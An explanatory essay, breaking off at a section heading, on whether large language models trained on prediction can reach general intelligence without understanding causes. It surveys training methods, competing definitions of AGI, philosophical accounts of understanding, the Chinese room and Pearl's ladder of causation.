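# Whether large language models can reach general intelligence without understanding why things happen

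## What the question asks

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. LLMs underlie chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and some of the companies that build them aim to create artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system with roughly human breadth and depth of ability. Some researchers hold that training on prediction can teach a system what tends to follow what but not why, and that a system cannot be generally intelligent without understanding why. Others reply that a system that predicts well enough will come to understand why, or that general intelligence does not require such understanding. In this dispute, understanding why something is so means grasping its causes or grounds well enough to say what would be different if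 they were different.

### Predicting the next token

An LLM works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given the text so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and some current models have more than 200,000, according to the philosopher Pietsch in *Words as Difference Makers* (2026). To write an answer, the system picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the process until it predicts the end of the answer. *RLP* (2025), a paper on pre-training methods, traces the idea of predicting the next word from the preceding words to Claude Shannon in 1951.

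Training on this task is called pre-training, and it needs no human labels, because the text itself holds the right answer. Suppose a text runs "The barometer is falling, so expect a storm tonight", and the model gives the last three tokens, as it reaches each of them, probabilities of 1/2 ("a"), 1/4 ("storm") and 1/8 ("tonight"). The penalty for each token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. With logarithms to base 2 the penalties are 1, 2 and 3, and their average, 2, is the loss. In general, as in *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025), the loss on a text of n tokens is

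L = −(1/n) × Σ log p(token i | all tokens before i).

The optimisation procedure, called gradient descent, then adjusts the network's weights slightly in the direction that lowers L, and repeats this over an enormous number of texts. Researchers often report the result as perplexity, which converts the average loss into a number of equally likely options: a loss of 2, using base-2 logarithms, gives a perplexity of 4, the same uncertainty as a choice among four equally likely tokens. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that in November 2026 OpenAI published the improvement in its models' perplexity over time and proposed the figure as a measure for pacing AI development.

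The formula has no term for causes, truth or explanation. A model can lower its loss by learning any regularity that raises the probability it gives to the actual next token, whether that is a fact about weather or a habit of people who write about weather. The loss also falls according to power laws as developers add parameters, data and computing power. One of the main disputes is whether a model can keep lowering the loss without at some point representing the processes that the text describes, and the formula alone does not settle it.

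### What later training and tools add

After pre-training, today's systems go through post-training. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers usually train the model on chosen examples, then use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. The reward may follow human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, an automatic check that the answer is correct. Developers have also trained models to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The report's example is a riddle about a thing that is dark in the morning, lives up high until ground and sits dry until drowned. A model without reasoning steps answered "sugar cube" and then made up a justification for each line. A reasoning model tested a pencil, coffee beans and a candle against the clues and chose the coffee bean.

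Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, show on a small scale what adding reinforcement learning can do. They trained small models to say whether the number of ones in a string of 50 bits is odd or even. A quarter of the training examples worked through the string bit by bit, and the rest gave only the answer. After more than ten million examples of next-token prediction alone, the models still did no better than chance when they gave their most likely output. Reinforcement learning on far fewer additional examples raised their accuracy to 100%, and their responses grew from one token to fifty.

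The models had already learned the long method from prediction, but they used it only about a quarter of the time, as often as it appeared in the training examples, so their most likely output was a short guess. Rewarding correct answers made the long method the usual one. The experiment shows that a model's performance after prediction alone can be a poor guide to what it has learned. It does not support the idea that reinforcement learning creates abilities from nothing, because the data contained correct worked solutions from the start, as the paper assumes internet text does too.

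Developers also surround the model with software that lets it search the web, run programs and keep notes, which can greatly affect how well it performs. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's newest model, took ARC-AGI-3, a test in which a system must work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. It scored 62.7% with the test organiser's standard software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests, according to AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) argue for testing the whole system because its parts are increasingly hard to separate. They concede that this is a little like saying that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator.

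Large language models still produce output one token at a time, so "it only predicts the next word" describes the form of their output accurately. But that description omits their use of tools and the part of training that rewards correct output rather than likely output.

### Observing, intervening and imagining otherwise

A barometer illustrates what prediction might miss. Falling air pressure moves the needle and also tends to bring storms, so a low reading is a good sign of a storm but doesn't cause one. Suppose that storms come on 10% of all days, but on 70% of days when the barometer reads low. Someone who sees a low reading should put the chance of a storm at 70%. If someone instead opens the case and pushes the needle down, the chance stays at 10%, because moving the needle doesn't change the weather or reveal anything about it.

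What to expect after *seeing* a low barometer reading is a different question from what to expect after *making* the reading low. The second is about an intervention, which means setting a variable from outside and is written do(X = x) in the technical literature. We can answer the first question from a table of past readings and storms, but the table by itself isn't enough to answer the second, because it would also fit a world in which barometer needles caused storms.

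Counterfactual questions ask how a particular past case would have turned out if something had been different. Yesterday the barometer needle fell and a storm came. If somebody had jammed the needle, the storm would still have come, but if the air pressure had stayed high, it probably would not have. Answering such questions requires keeping fixed what is known about yesterday, changing one thing and working out the consequences. The computer scientist Judea Pearl has built these distinctions into a formal hierarchy, and much of his case against purely statistical learning rests on it.

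Next-token prediction appears to be a task of observation, in which a model uses the text so far as evidence to predict the next token. A model might still learn about interventions this way, because people write about experiments and their results. A system that can run programs can also intervene directly, by changing a line of code and observing the result. A correct answer about barometers is weak evidence of causal understanding, because the example is standard in textbooks and the model may have read it.

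### Which kind of reason

The word "reason" covers at least three things, which people easily confuse when arguing about AI. The reason a bridge fell may be a corroded bolt, which is a *cause*, an event or condition that brought another about. The reason two odd numbers always add up to an even number is a *ground*. Each odd number can be divided into pairs with one unit left over, and the two leftover units make another pair. Nothing brought this about at any particular time, and nobody can intervene to prevent it. We can still say what would differ in a similar case, though. If one number were odd and the other even, the single leftover unit would have no partner. Someone who carries an umbrella to keep dry has a third kind of reason, a *reason for acting*.

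The question is about causes and grounds, not about whether an AI system has purposes of its own. The difference between causes and grounds affects how to read the evidence, because some of LLMs' most striking results are in mathematics. An argument that passively observed data cannot reveal causes is, by itself, weak evidence about whether a model can grasp why a theorem holds. A good proof is likewise weak evidence that the model that produced it could find out why a bridge fell.

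### What counts as general intelligence

Mark Gubrud used the term AGI in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001, as Burnell and colleagues recount. People who use the term have never agreed on a definition. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, sorts the proposed definitions by what each counts as an achievement and concludes that the best-known ones measure different quantities, so people who use different definitions may still disagree about a system after seeing more evidence. Three families of definitions matter most for the question of understanding.

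The economic family of definitions is based on work. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) dates this definition to 2018. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists one version that compares machines with a typical member of a profession and a harder one that compares them with experts. Under any of these definitions, understanding why things happen matters only if the work cannot be done without it.

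Another family of definitions measures the breadth and depth of cognitive ability. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines an AGI as a system that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It scores systems on ten abilities taken from a leading theory of human intelligence. GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. These scores are now old, but they show that a system can fall short of AGI for reasons that have little to do with understanding why things happen. GPT-5 earned seven points out of ten for on-the-spot reasoning, which includes discovering the principle behind a phenomenon, and none for storing new long-term memories. Burnell and colleagues also use ten abilities, and their list includes causal knowledge, reasoning about cause and effect, and inference to the best explanation. Their standard therefore includes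 some understanding of why things happen, though they judge it by what a system accomplishes, not how.

The remaining family of definitions measures learning. François Chollet's 2019 definition equates intelligence with "skill-acquisition efficiency", which is how well a system turns what it already has and the experience it gets into skill at new and difficult tasks. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) quotes it alongside several rivals. High scores count for less under this definition if they depend on vast practice. Understanding why things happen is plausibly most useful here, because someone who knows why a method works can tell when it will stop working, but the definition does not require it.

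By early December 2026 people were already disputing whether AGI had arrived. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were among the strongest models, and Zvi's *AI #195* reports that they tied on one broad index of capability and were three points apart on another. On 20 November the Anthropic researcher Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers open since the nineteenth century. Anthropic has since cut the proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000 in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. Two days after the announcement Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived, and Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of LLMs, answered that no car could yet drive itself in all conditions, as El Cronista's *Elon Musk, Tesla and SpaceX chief, on AI* (2026) reports. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman,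 and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had already said in September that AGI was here, without defining it, as AGI Society points out. Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term, told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that GPT-6 Astra was faster than he was but lacked a creative spark. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick defined AGI as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He judged that Fable 5.2 only "almost" met this definition, because it still fell well behind people in parts of many tasks.

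### The argument in premises

The sceptical case has a short form:

1. General intelligence requires understanding why.
2. Training on prediction cannot produce understanding why.
3. So LLMs cannot become AGI.

Pearl is the best-known defender of both premises. In *The Book of Why* (2018) he wrote that deep learning had produced "machines with truly impressive abilities but no intelligence". TechRadar's *Quote of the day by computer scientist Judea Pearl* applies this line to today's LLMs, most of which did not exist when he wrote it. Other sceptics reach the same conclusion on different grounds, holding that explanations are not in the data at all and that somebody has to invent them.

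People who think that good prediction requires understanding can accept premise 1 and reject premise 2. Pietsch cites the view of Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, that predicting text well leads a model to discover the laws that generated it. Pietsch's own version is that text from very many contexts lets a model find out which circumstances make a difference, much as an experimenter does by varying one thing at a time. Others reject premise 1 because they define general intelligence by what a system can do, and some of them conclude that AGI is already here. A person can also reject both premises.

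The conclusion also does not follow from the premises as stated. Premise 2 is about prediction, but current LLMs also learn from rewards and act through tools. Someone could accept both premises and still expect LLMs to reach AGI, because they think these additions supply what prediction does not. To rule this out, a sceptic has to extend premise 2 to everything that developers now add, and that claim is harder to defend.

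"Understanding" must also mean the same thing in both premises. If it means being able to say correctly what would change if the causes or grounds were different, premise 1 is plausible and experiments can test premise 2. If it means some inner state beyond such answers, premise 2 becomes very hard to refute, but premise 1 loses much of its support because none of the three families of definition requires such a state.

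## What it takes to understand why

The sceptical argument must use "understanding" in the same sense in both premises, and philosophers of science have proposed several senses. A good predictor would do very well by one of the older ones. In the mid-twentieth century, Carl Hempel held that we explain an event by deducing it from laws of nature and the circumstances, or by showing from statistical laws that it was likely. The philosopher James Woodward writes in *Explanation* that, for Hempel, such arguments let us understand why the event happened by showing that it was to be expected.

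The barometer is a problem for this view. Suppose it were a strict law that a storm follows every sharp fall of the needle. Anyone could then deduce tonight's storm from the law and the reading, but the reading would not be the reason the storm came. Someone can therefore have excellent grounds for expecting an event without understanding why it happens. Later accounts differ over what else understanding requires.

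### Answering what-if questions

Woodward holds that the possibility of intervention and manipulation is essential to causation and explanation, according to a review of his 2003 book *Making Things Happen* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. On this view, an explanation shows how the outcome would change if someone changed the factors it cites. Low air pressure therefore helps to explain the storm, but the position of the barometer needle does not.

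Woodward's test for understanding why something happens is whether someone can answer questions of the form "What if things had been different?" In their interdisciplinary review *Machine understanding* (2026), Chen, Grimm and colleagues interpret Woodward as saying that "seeing" or "grasping" how things connect is just this ability. On this account, understanding comes in degrees. A driver who knows that the car will stop if the tank runs dry can answer one such question about the engine, while a mechanic can answer hundreds. The account also doesn't require any particular internal mechanism, so an LLM that reliably gave the right answers would qualify.

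The word "reliably" is important here because a system that had memorised the answers to a thousand what-if questions would pass any test drawn from those thousand. A tester therefore has to ask about cases the system has not seen.

### Abilities, or a grasp of the explanation

Alison Hills's "Understanding Why" (2016) lists the abilities involved in understanding why something is true. Someone who understands why p is true, where q is the reason, can follow another person's explanation of it and give one in their own words. They can infer p from q and, when told that p, give q as the reason. They can also do both in similar cases that nobody has explained to them. *Better Understanding, Understanding Better* (Wei 2026) repeats a standard example of someone who falls short. A child hears that faulty wiring caused a fire, and so knows the cause, but cannot explain how faulty wiring starts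 fires. The child could repeat the sentence and still not know whether switching off the power would have prevented the fire. An LLM trained on human text has seen many such sentences, so its ability to repeat them is weak evidence of understanding.

Hills also denies that understanding requires knowledge. Wilkenfeld, in *Understanding as Compression*, retells her case of a student who learns from a good book why Napoleon was a great general, then ignores a normally reliable teacher who tells her that he was not. Her belief may no longer count as knowledge, because she has dismissed good evidence against it, but she seems to understand Napoleon's greatness as well as before. Whether understanding why is just a form of knowledge remains among the most debated questions in the field, according to Morita (2024), in *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause*. The question matters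 for machines because philosophers usually take knowledge to involve belief, and whether LLMs have beliefs is itself controversial. Hills's account faces the same difficulty, because it also requires a correct belief that p because q, along with the abilities. Chen and colleagues suggest extending knowledge-based accounts to machines by letting other representations with similar causal or explanatory content replace beliefs.

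Strevens (2013) argues in *No Understanding without Explanation* that a person understands why something happens if and only if they grasp a correct explanation of it. Hills also requires the explanation to be correct, so on both accounts people who are skilled at using a false explanation do not count as understanding. For example, young-earth creationists believe that a great flood carved the Grand Canyon within about a year. They may follow this explanation, extend it and feel enlightened by it, but they still do not understand how the canyon formed.

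Strevens applies the same standard to a case from the philosopher Peter Lipton, in which two boxers agree that the better one will lose on purpose in the tenth round. In the fifth round, the weaker boxer knocks the better one out with a lucky punch. A spectator who knows about the deal has predicted the winner correctly. Lipton thought that such a spectator could understand why the weaker man won, while Strevens says that the spectator has the wrong explanation. A Woodward-style test supports Strevens on this fight, since the knockout would have happened without the deal. But the spectator does understand why the weaker man would have won even without the lucky punch.

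Grasping an explanation takes more than knowing the statements in it. Strevens imagines someone who knows Newton's laws and has heard from a reliable source that they entail Kepler's laws of planetary motion, but cannot see how. This person knows every statement in the explanation and still does not understand Kepler's laws. Strevens says that being able to construct an explanation is strong evidence of understanding, but not a precondition for it. Many of us understand the tides after someone has explained them, though we could never have worked them out from the theory of gravity. By this standard, an LLM that has never produced a new explanation could still understand many old ones.

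In 2013 Strevens called "grasp" the fundamental relation between mind and world but left it unexplained, which made his account hard to apply to a machine. In *Grasp and Scientific Understanding* (2024), he says that we grasp a property to the extent that we can recognise instances of it. Recognition is an ability that experimenters can test, so his view is now closer to Hills's.

### Understanding as compression

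Wilkenfeld contrasts a logician with a student who has crammed for an exam. The student may have memorised a proof of 20 or 30 steps that the logician could not recite, but if the student forgets one step, the rest is lost. The logician remembers a few rules and strategies and rebuilds the proof when needed. Wilkenfeld claims that understanding consists in the logician's state. On this account, one person understands a thing better than another, in a given context, to the extent that they can generate more useful information about it from an accurate and shorter description.

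He measures the length of a description by adding the length of the general hypothesis to the length of the extra detail needed to recover the data from it. A million digits that alternate between 0 and 1 reduce to "alternate, starting with 0", but a million coin tosses have no such summary, so nearly all of their description is detail. Preferring short descriptions also guards against mistaking noise for a pattern. A curve complicated enough to pass through every measured point will usually predict the next point worse than a simple curve that misses each by a little.

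The account covers mathematics and philosophy, where there are no causes to find, and Wilkenfeld counts this as an advantage. It also seems to allow for understanding in LLMs, since a model that predicts text well can be used to store that text in fewer bits. But Wilkenfeld ties understanding to persons, and he denies that every compression counts as understanding. A computer might shorten a proof by exploiting repeated strings of symbols, but he does not think a person who did the same would understand the proof better as a result. Whether an LLM's compression resembles the logician's rules or the repeated strings depends on what training has built inside it.

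### Naming the system, the target and the kind

These accounts were written with people in mind. Chen and colleagues adapt them to machines by treating understanding as a relation between a system and a target. They ask anyone who makes a claim about understanding to specify the system, the target and the kind of understanding.

A claim about understanding may concern LLMs as a type of machine or one trained system, such as GPT-4. Chen and colleagues call a trained system with access to a search engine or a calculator an embedded system. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3, for example, belong to two different embedded systems. A model and the person prompting it can also count together as a distributed system, in which understanding need not reside in either part alone. The claim also needs to specify what is understood, because a system may understand English grammar without understanding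 English jokes, and success in one domain does not show understanding in the other.

Chen and colleagues distinguish two kinds of accounts of understanding. On *model-based* accounts, understanding consists in what a system has inside, such as a representation of how one quantity depends on another, while on *ability-based* accounts it consists in what the system can do. Woodward's test and Hills's list fit the ability-based kind. Wilkenfeld combines the two by requiring both a compact representation and the ability to unpack it.

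Either family can add a requirement about history. Suppose an image classifier sorts a picture into "class 949". This is a judgement about strawberries because the training pictures in that class showed strawberries and the people who labelled them meant strawberries. Chen and colleagues also imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient called Alex. Learning about a different Alex, whom it has never met, would have left it in exactly the same internal state. To say that it understands only the first Alex, we have to rely on its history. Some philosophers think that LLMs have a suitable history indirectly, because people who had dealt with strawberries wrote the text they were trained on. Others require closer contact with the world. The philosopher Cheryl Chen argues in the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025) that genuine understanding requires being "embedded in the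 world in a way that ChatGPT is not".

The remaining optional requirement is conscious experience. Chen and colleagues do not choose among these accounts, but they want people to say whether a piece of evidence *constitutes* understanding or only *indicates* it. A high mark in a bar exam indicates that a human candidate understands the law, partly because people who get such marks have usually also studied cases and can apply what they learned. This may not be true of a machine that gets the same mark, so the inference that it understands the law needs a separate defence.

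### A table against a formula

Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference this choice makes with two simple systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP is a stored table of observed times and distances. EQUATION computes d = ½ × g × t², where g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared near the ground. For a two-second fall, it returns 19.6 metres. The formula ignores air resistance, which affected the observations in the table. LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right on a test, and EQUATION gets 76% on the same test.

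| What understanding consists in | Which system has more of it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The score on this test | LOOK-UP | 83% against 76% |
| An ability that extends to new cases | EQUATION | It gives a distance for any time, and LOOK-UP has none for a time outside its table |
| An internal model | EQUATION | It represents how distance depends on time |
| A model or ability with the right history | Depends on the history | Real measurements would connect LOOK-UP to actual falls, though hardly to gravity in general; nobody has said where EQUATION came from |
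| A model or ability with conscious experience | Neither, so far as we can tell | The description gives no sign of experience in either system |

A test separates LOOK-UP from the formula better when it changes the conditions that produced the data than when it picks a time between two stored ones. Someone could improve LOOK-UP by adding a rule that fills gaps with a straight line between neighbouring entries. In a vacuum, objects fall 19.6 metres in two seconds and 44.1 metres in three, so the rule would give 31.9 metres for two and a half seconds. The formula gives 30.6, close enough that a lenient examiner might pass the patched table. On the Moon, where gravity is about a sixth as strong, the table is useless, while anyone who can change g in the formula gets a good answer at once.

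EQUATION's understanding has limits too. Strevens treats an idealised model as a claim that the things it leaves out make no difference. Air resistance makes almost no difference to a steel ball dropped from a table, so the formula belongs to a correct explanation of that fall, but the claim is false for a sheet of paper. EQUATION therefore has at best some understanding of how dense objects fall over short distances, not of falling objects in general. Many people would hesitate to credit one line of arithmetic with understanding anything. The comparison still shows that a system can score higher on a test and have less of what most of the accounts require for understanding.

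Neither family of accounts makes understanding easy to measure. Under an ability-based account, researchers have to infer a general ability from a finite number of answers, and scores become poor evidence once developers train systems to raise them. Under a model-based account, researchers have to specify which internal properties matter and show that those properties affect what the system does. Chen and colleagues give the example of a person whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who keeps misapplying it. We would hesitate to say that this person understands the law, and LLMs also sometimes define a concept correctly and then misapply it.

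### The Chinese room and Block's machine

If understanding is an ability, anything with that ability understands. Two thought experiments describe systems that seem to have the ability and nothing else.

In 1980 John Searle imagined a person who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with a book of instructions. People outside pass in messages in Chinese. The person follows the instructions, matching characters by their shapes, and passes out replies as good as a native speaker's. Searle concluded that following a program cannot by itself amount to understanding, since the person follows the program without understanding the Chinese.

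The main reply to Searle is that he asks about the wrong system. The person is only one part of the room, much as a brain region is only one part of a Chinese speaker, and the whole arrangement of person, book and notes might understand. Searle answered that the person could memorise the book, do all the work in their head and still not understand a word of Chinese. His critics replied that one head would then run two systems, and that asking the English-speaking one would not show whether the Chinese-speaking one understands. Searle and these critics agree on what the room can do, so further tests of its answers could not settle whether it understands. Their dispute shows why a claim about understanding needs to say which system it is about. In Chen and colleagues' terms, that could be the person alone or the distributed system that includes the book.

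Chen and colleagues loosely compare the person in Searle's Chinese room with LOOK-UP, but Searle's argument is broader than that comparison suggests. He would have drawn the same conclusion whatever program the book contained, even one that simulated a Chinese speaker's brain cell by cell. If his argument works, it also counts against model-based accounts on which the right computational structure is enough for understanding.

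Ned Block (1981) imagined a machine that converses using only a look-up table. The table stores every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour. When someone types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with the conversation so far and prints the next line. It would pass an hour-long Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging text with both. Block thought it would be no more intelligent than a toaster, because everything clever in its answers came from the people who filled the table.

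Critics usually reply that nobody could build Block's machine. If each of 50 turns allowed only 1,000 sensible continuations, its table would need 10¹⁵⁰ entries, and the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Any real system that talks sensibly for an hour must therefore use a more compact method than looking up whole conversations. Block answered that his machine only has to be conceivable to show that good answers are not the same as intelligence.

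Block and his critics can both be right, because his point is about what understanding is and theirs is about what counts as evidence for it. The critics' arithmetic also applies to LLMs, which have far too few parameters to store every conversation they could have. If a model correctly answers a wide range of questions that people have not asked before, that is good evidence that it contains something more compact than a lookup table. But when it answers a common question, it may still be retrieving an answer that appeared many times in its training data.

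### Whether understanding must be conscious

Some people conclude from the Chinese room that the missing ingredient is conscious experience, because the person in the room sees only shapes where a Chinese speaker would hear meaning. If understanding why always required experience, the sceptical argument about LLMs would no longer be about training on prediction. A hand-built causal model of the weather, of the sort that Pearl recommends, would also lack understanding unless it was conscious. And since there is no widely accepted way to measure experience, no set of correct answers about storms or bridges could settle whether a machine understood them.

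The case that understanding requires experience is strongest when the thing to be understood is partly an experience. Chen and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Turner, in which a girl of 13 hears from her mother that she doesn't know what love is. The mother means that her daughter has not yet experienced love, even if she can use the word correctly. Understanding another person's grief plausibly requires some sense of what grief is like. Some recent philosophers suggest that imagining also matters for understanding other kinds of things. Someone who knows that the Sun is about 1,300,000 times the size of the Earth may still gain something from seeing a bowling ball next to a peppercorn.

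Many philosophers nonetheless deny that understanding in general depends on experience, partly because feeling that you understand something is a poor guide to whether you do. In *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding*, Trout argues that this feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good explanation. He traces it partly to overconfidence and to hindsight bias, our tendency to think afterwards that we saw a result coming. Chemists who believed burning things release a substance called phlogiston presumably felt they understood combustion when they did not. But Trout's evidence concerns only this feeling, so someone could still hold that understanding needs another kind of conscious experience.

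A further reason is that experience may be a way for people to gain understanding without being part of the understanding itself. Chen and colleagues suggest that falling in love might be the only way for a person to build an accurate mental model of love, but that once the model is built, the person understands love by using it. There is little support for even the claim that experience is the only way to build a model of what causes fires, floods and bridge collapses. Requiring experience therefore seems reasonable for understanding other people, but poorly supported for the causal understanding that the sceptical argument is about.

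### Several kinds of understanding

In "The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models" (2023), Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer proposed that there may be several kinds of understanding, each suited to different problems. Human understanding, as they describe it, relies on concepts and causal models that let us work from little experience. LLMs draw on statistical regularities in more text than anyone could read. Mitchell and Krakauer expected LLMs to do best where much knowledge has been recorded, and people to do best where knowledge is scarce and causal mechanisms are strong. They called for a science to work out the strengths and limits of each kind of understanding.

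Under the proposal, "In some ways" is a sensible answer to "Does it understand?" This does not settle the dispute about general intelligence, because it leaves open whether the kind of understanding that LLMs have is enough for the tasks in which people rely on causal models. The proposal also based its contrast on the models of 2023, before developers widely used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Experiments are needed to determine whether today's LLMs still fall on the statistical side. The philosophers Beckmann and Queloz have since proposed levels of understanding that depend on what researchers find inside a model.

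### Why salt melts ice on roads

Suppose somebody asks an LLM why salt melts ice on roads. A good answer starts from the thin film of liquid water on the ice. Water molecules constantly leave the ice for the film while others freeze back onto the ice, and at 0 °C the two processes balance. Salt dissolves in the film and dilutes the water, so fewer molecules freeze back while melting goes on as before. The ice therefore keeps melting unless the temperature drops below a new, lower freezing point.

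Almost any current model can write that paragraph, and it was probably trained on many like it. Before judging what the paragraph is worth, we have to specify which system we are evaluating. If the model found the answer by searching the web, at most the model and the search engine together deserve credit for understanding. Wilkenfeld would give them little credit even then, because he says that knowing whom to ask does not amount to understanding.

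On Woodward's account, we would test a model's understanding by asking what happens when the conditions change. Salt would not melt ice at −30 °C, because even the strongest brine of ordinary salt freezes at about −21 °C. Sand would not work because it does not dissolve, and sugar would work only weakly, since a gram of salt releases about twelve times as many dissolved particles as a gram of sugar. These facts are in textbooks too, so it would be better to ask about an invented substance whose particles join up in pairs once they dissolve. The model should say that this substance would lower the freezing point by about half as much as it would without pairing.

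Hills would want the model to do more with the explanation, such as find the mistake in someone else's version and apply the same reasoning to antifreeze in a car radiator. Strevens stresses that the explanation must also be correct. A model that assumed, without saying so, that salt warms the ice would still correctly predict melting on most winter roads. We could detect the error by asking what happens to the temperature when someone stirs salt into crushed ice at 0 °C in an insulated bucket. The temperature falls because melting absorbs heat. Wilkenfeld would want all of these answers to follow from a few principles about dissolved particles and to agree with one another. If each answer depended on a separate memory, the model might get the sugar question right and the antifreeze question wrong, even though the same principles explain both.

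On a model-based account, even a perfect set of answers is only indirect evidence of understanding. For direct evidence, researchers would have to find something inside the network that tracks the concentration of dissolved particles, then change it and check that the model's answers about freezing changed to match. The second step is needed because a representation that has no effect on the answers would not count.

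If understanding requires a certain history, how hard that requirement is to meet depends on what kind of contact counts. If second-hand contact is enough, a model can get it from text by people who have salted roads and measured brines, though text generated by other models would weaken the link. If the system must have dealt with ice directly, a model trained only on text fails however well it answers. Anyone who thinks that understanding road salt takes conscious experience would need a test for experience in machines before judging whether a model understands it.

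## The argument that prediction cannot reveal causes

Judea Pearl's argument that prediction cannot produce understanding of causes is mathematical. It concerns what anyone, however clever, could work out from any number of observations, so it does not depend on consciousness or on a system's history. In the 1980s, Pearl developed Bayesian networks, diagrams of dots and arrows that let a computer reason efficiently about probabilities, and he believed that probability was enough to capture human reasoning. In an interview for The Peterman Pod's *Turing Award Winner*, he recalls that he changed his mind because experts who built these networks always drew the arrows from causes to effects and gave poor judgements when asked to reverse them.

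Pearl thinks algebra had hidden the difference between predicting something and causing it. An equation that links air pressure to a barometer reading can be solved for either one, so a robot that had only the equation might try to change tomorrow's weather by adjusting the barometer. Pearl took the idea of a one-way relation from programming, where copying the contents of A into B does not copy B into A.

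### Three levels of question

Pearl describes a part of the world with a structural causal model. The model has background variables, U, whose values are determined outside the model and follow a probability distribution. It also has a function for each observable variable, which computes that variable from its direct causes and U. We represent an intervention by replacing one variable's function with a constant and leaving the other functions unchanged. For example, forcing a barometer needle down replaces the function that made the needle follow the air pressure, but doesn't change the function that determines whether a storm occurs.

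Such a model answers three kinds of question, which Pearl arranges as a "ladder of causation". His examples in the interview are about smoking.

| Level | Notation | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Association (seeing) | P(Y \| X) | How long do heavy smokers live? |
| Intervention (doing) | P(Y \| do(X)) | How long would I live if I started smoking five packs a day? |
| Counterfactual (imagining) | P(Yₓ \| x′, y′) | I am 80, alert and a heavy smoker. Would I be as alert if I had never smoked? |

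Yₓ is the value Y would have had if X had been x. The counterfactual expression therefore involves two worlds: the actual one, where X was x′ and Y was y′, and an imagined one where X was x. The actual events matter because they give us information about this particular person. Someone who reaches 80 while smoking five packs a day probably has an unusual constitution, which should affect our guess about how they would have done without cigarettes.

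In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), Pearl sorted questions into three levels, from lowest to highest: observations, interventions and counterfactuals. He argued that a model that can answer counterfactual questions can also answer questions at the two lower levels, but that statistics alone cannot answer questions about interventions. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) uses the same levels and places supervised and unsupervised learning, which include next-token prediction, at the lowest.

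### Two worlds with the same observations

Suppose a simplified barometer shows either "high risk" or "low risk". In a typical hundred days, 40 have a high-risk reading and a storm, 10 have a high-risk reading and no storm, 10 have a low-risk reading and a storm, and 40 have a low-risk reading and no storm. Of the 50 days with a high-risk reading, 40 have a storm, so P(storm | high risk) = 0.8.

At least two causal models would produce exactly this record. In the *needle model*, the reading causes the weather. A fair coin sets the reading each morning, and the weather matches it on 80% of days. In the *pressure model*, air pressure is low on half of all days and affects both the barometer and the weather. The reading matches the pressure on 90% of days, the weather matches it on 87.5%, and the two kinds of error are independent. The reading and the weather agree when both match the pressure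 or both fail to, which happens with probability 0.9 × 0.875 + 0.1 × 0.125 = 0.8.

| | Needle model | Pressure model |
|---|---|---|
| P(storm \| high risk) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| P(storm \| do(high risk)) | 0.8 | 0.5 |

If somebody forces the barometer to show "high risk", the chance of a storm is 0.8 in the needle model. In the pressure model it stays at 0.5, because the forced reading no longer depends on the pressure. A longer record would not help to choose between the models, because it would only give the same four proportions more precisely. Even a system that had learned those proportions perfectly could not determine from them which probability is correct.

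The needle model's limits are obvious because we already know how barometers work. With an unfamiliar drug, the same limits can be dangerous. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020) describes an invented population in which a quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Nearly all the resistant patients also have high blood pressure, and nobody else does. Doctors give a drug mainly to patients with high blood pressure. In the records, 74% of patients who took the drug survived, against 32% of those who did not. But if everyone took it, only 25% would survive, and if nobody did, 40% would. The drug looks effective because most of the people who took it were resistant, but it kills everyone who is not. An excellent predictor trained on the records would correctly forecast which patients survive, but a health ministry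 that prescribed the drug more widely because of those forecasts would cause more deaths.

### Two worlds with the same experiments

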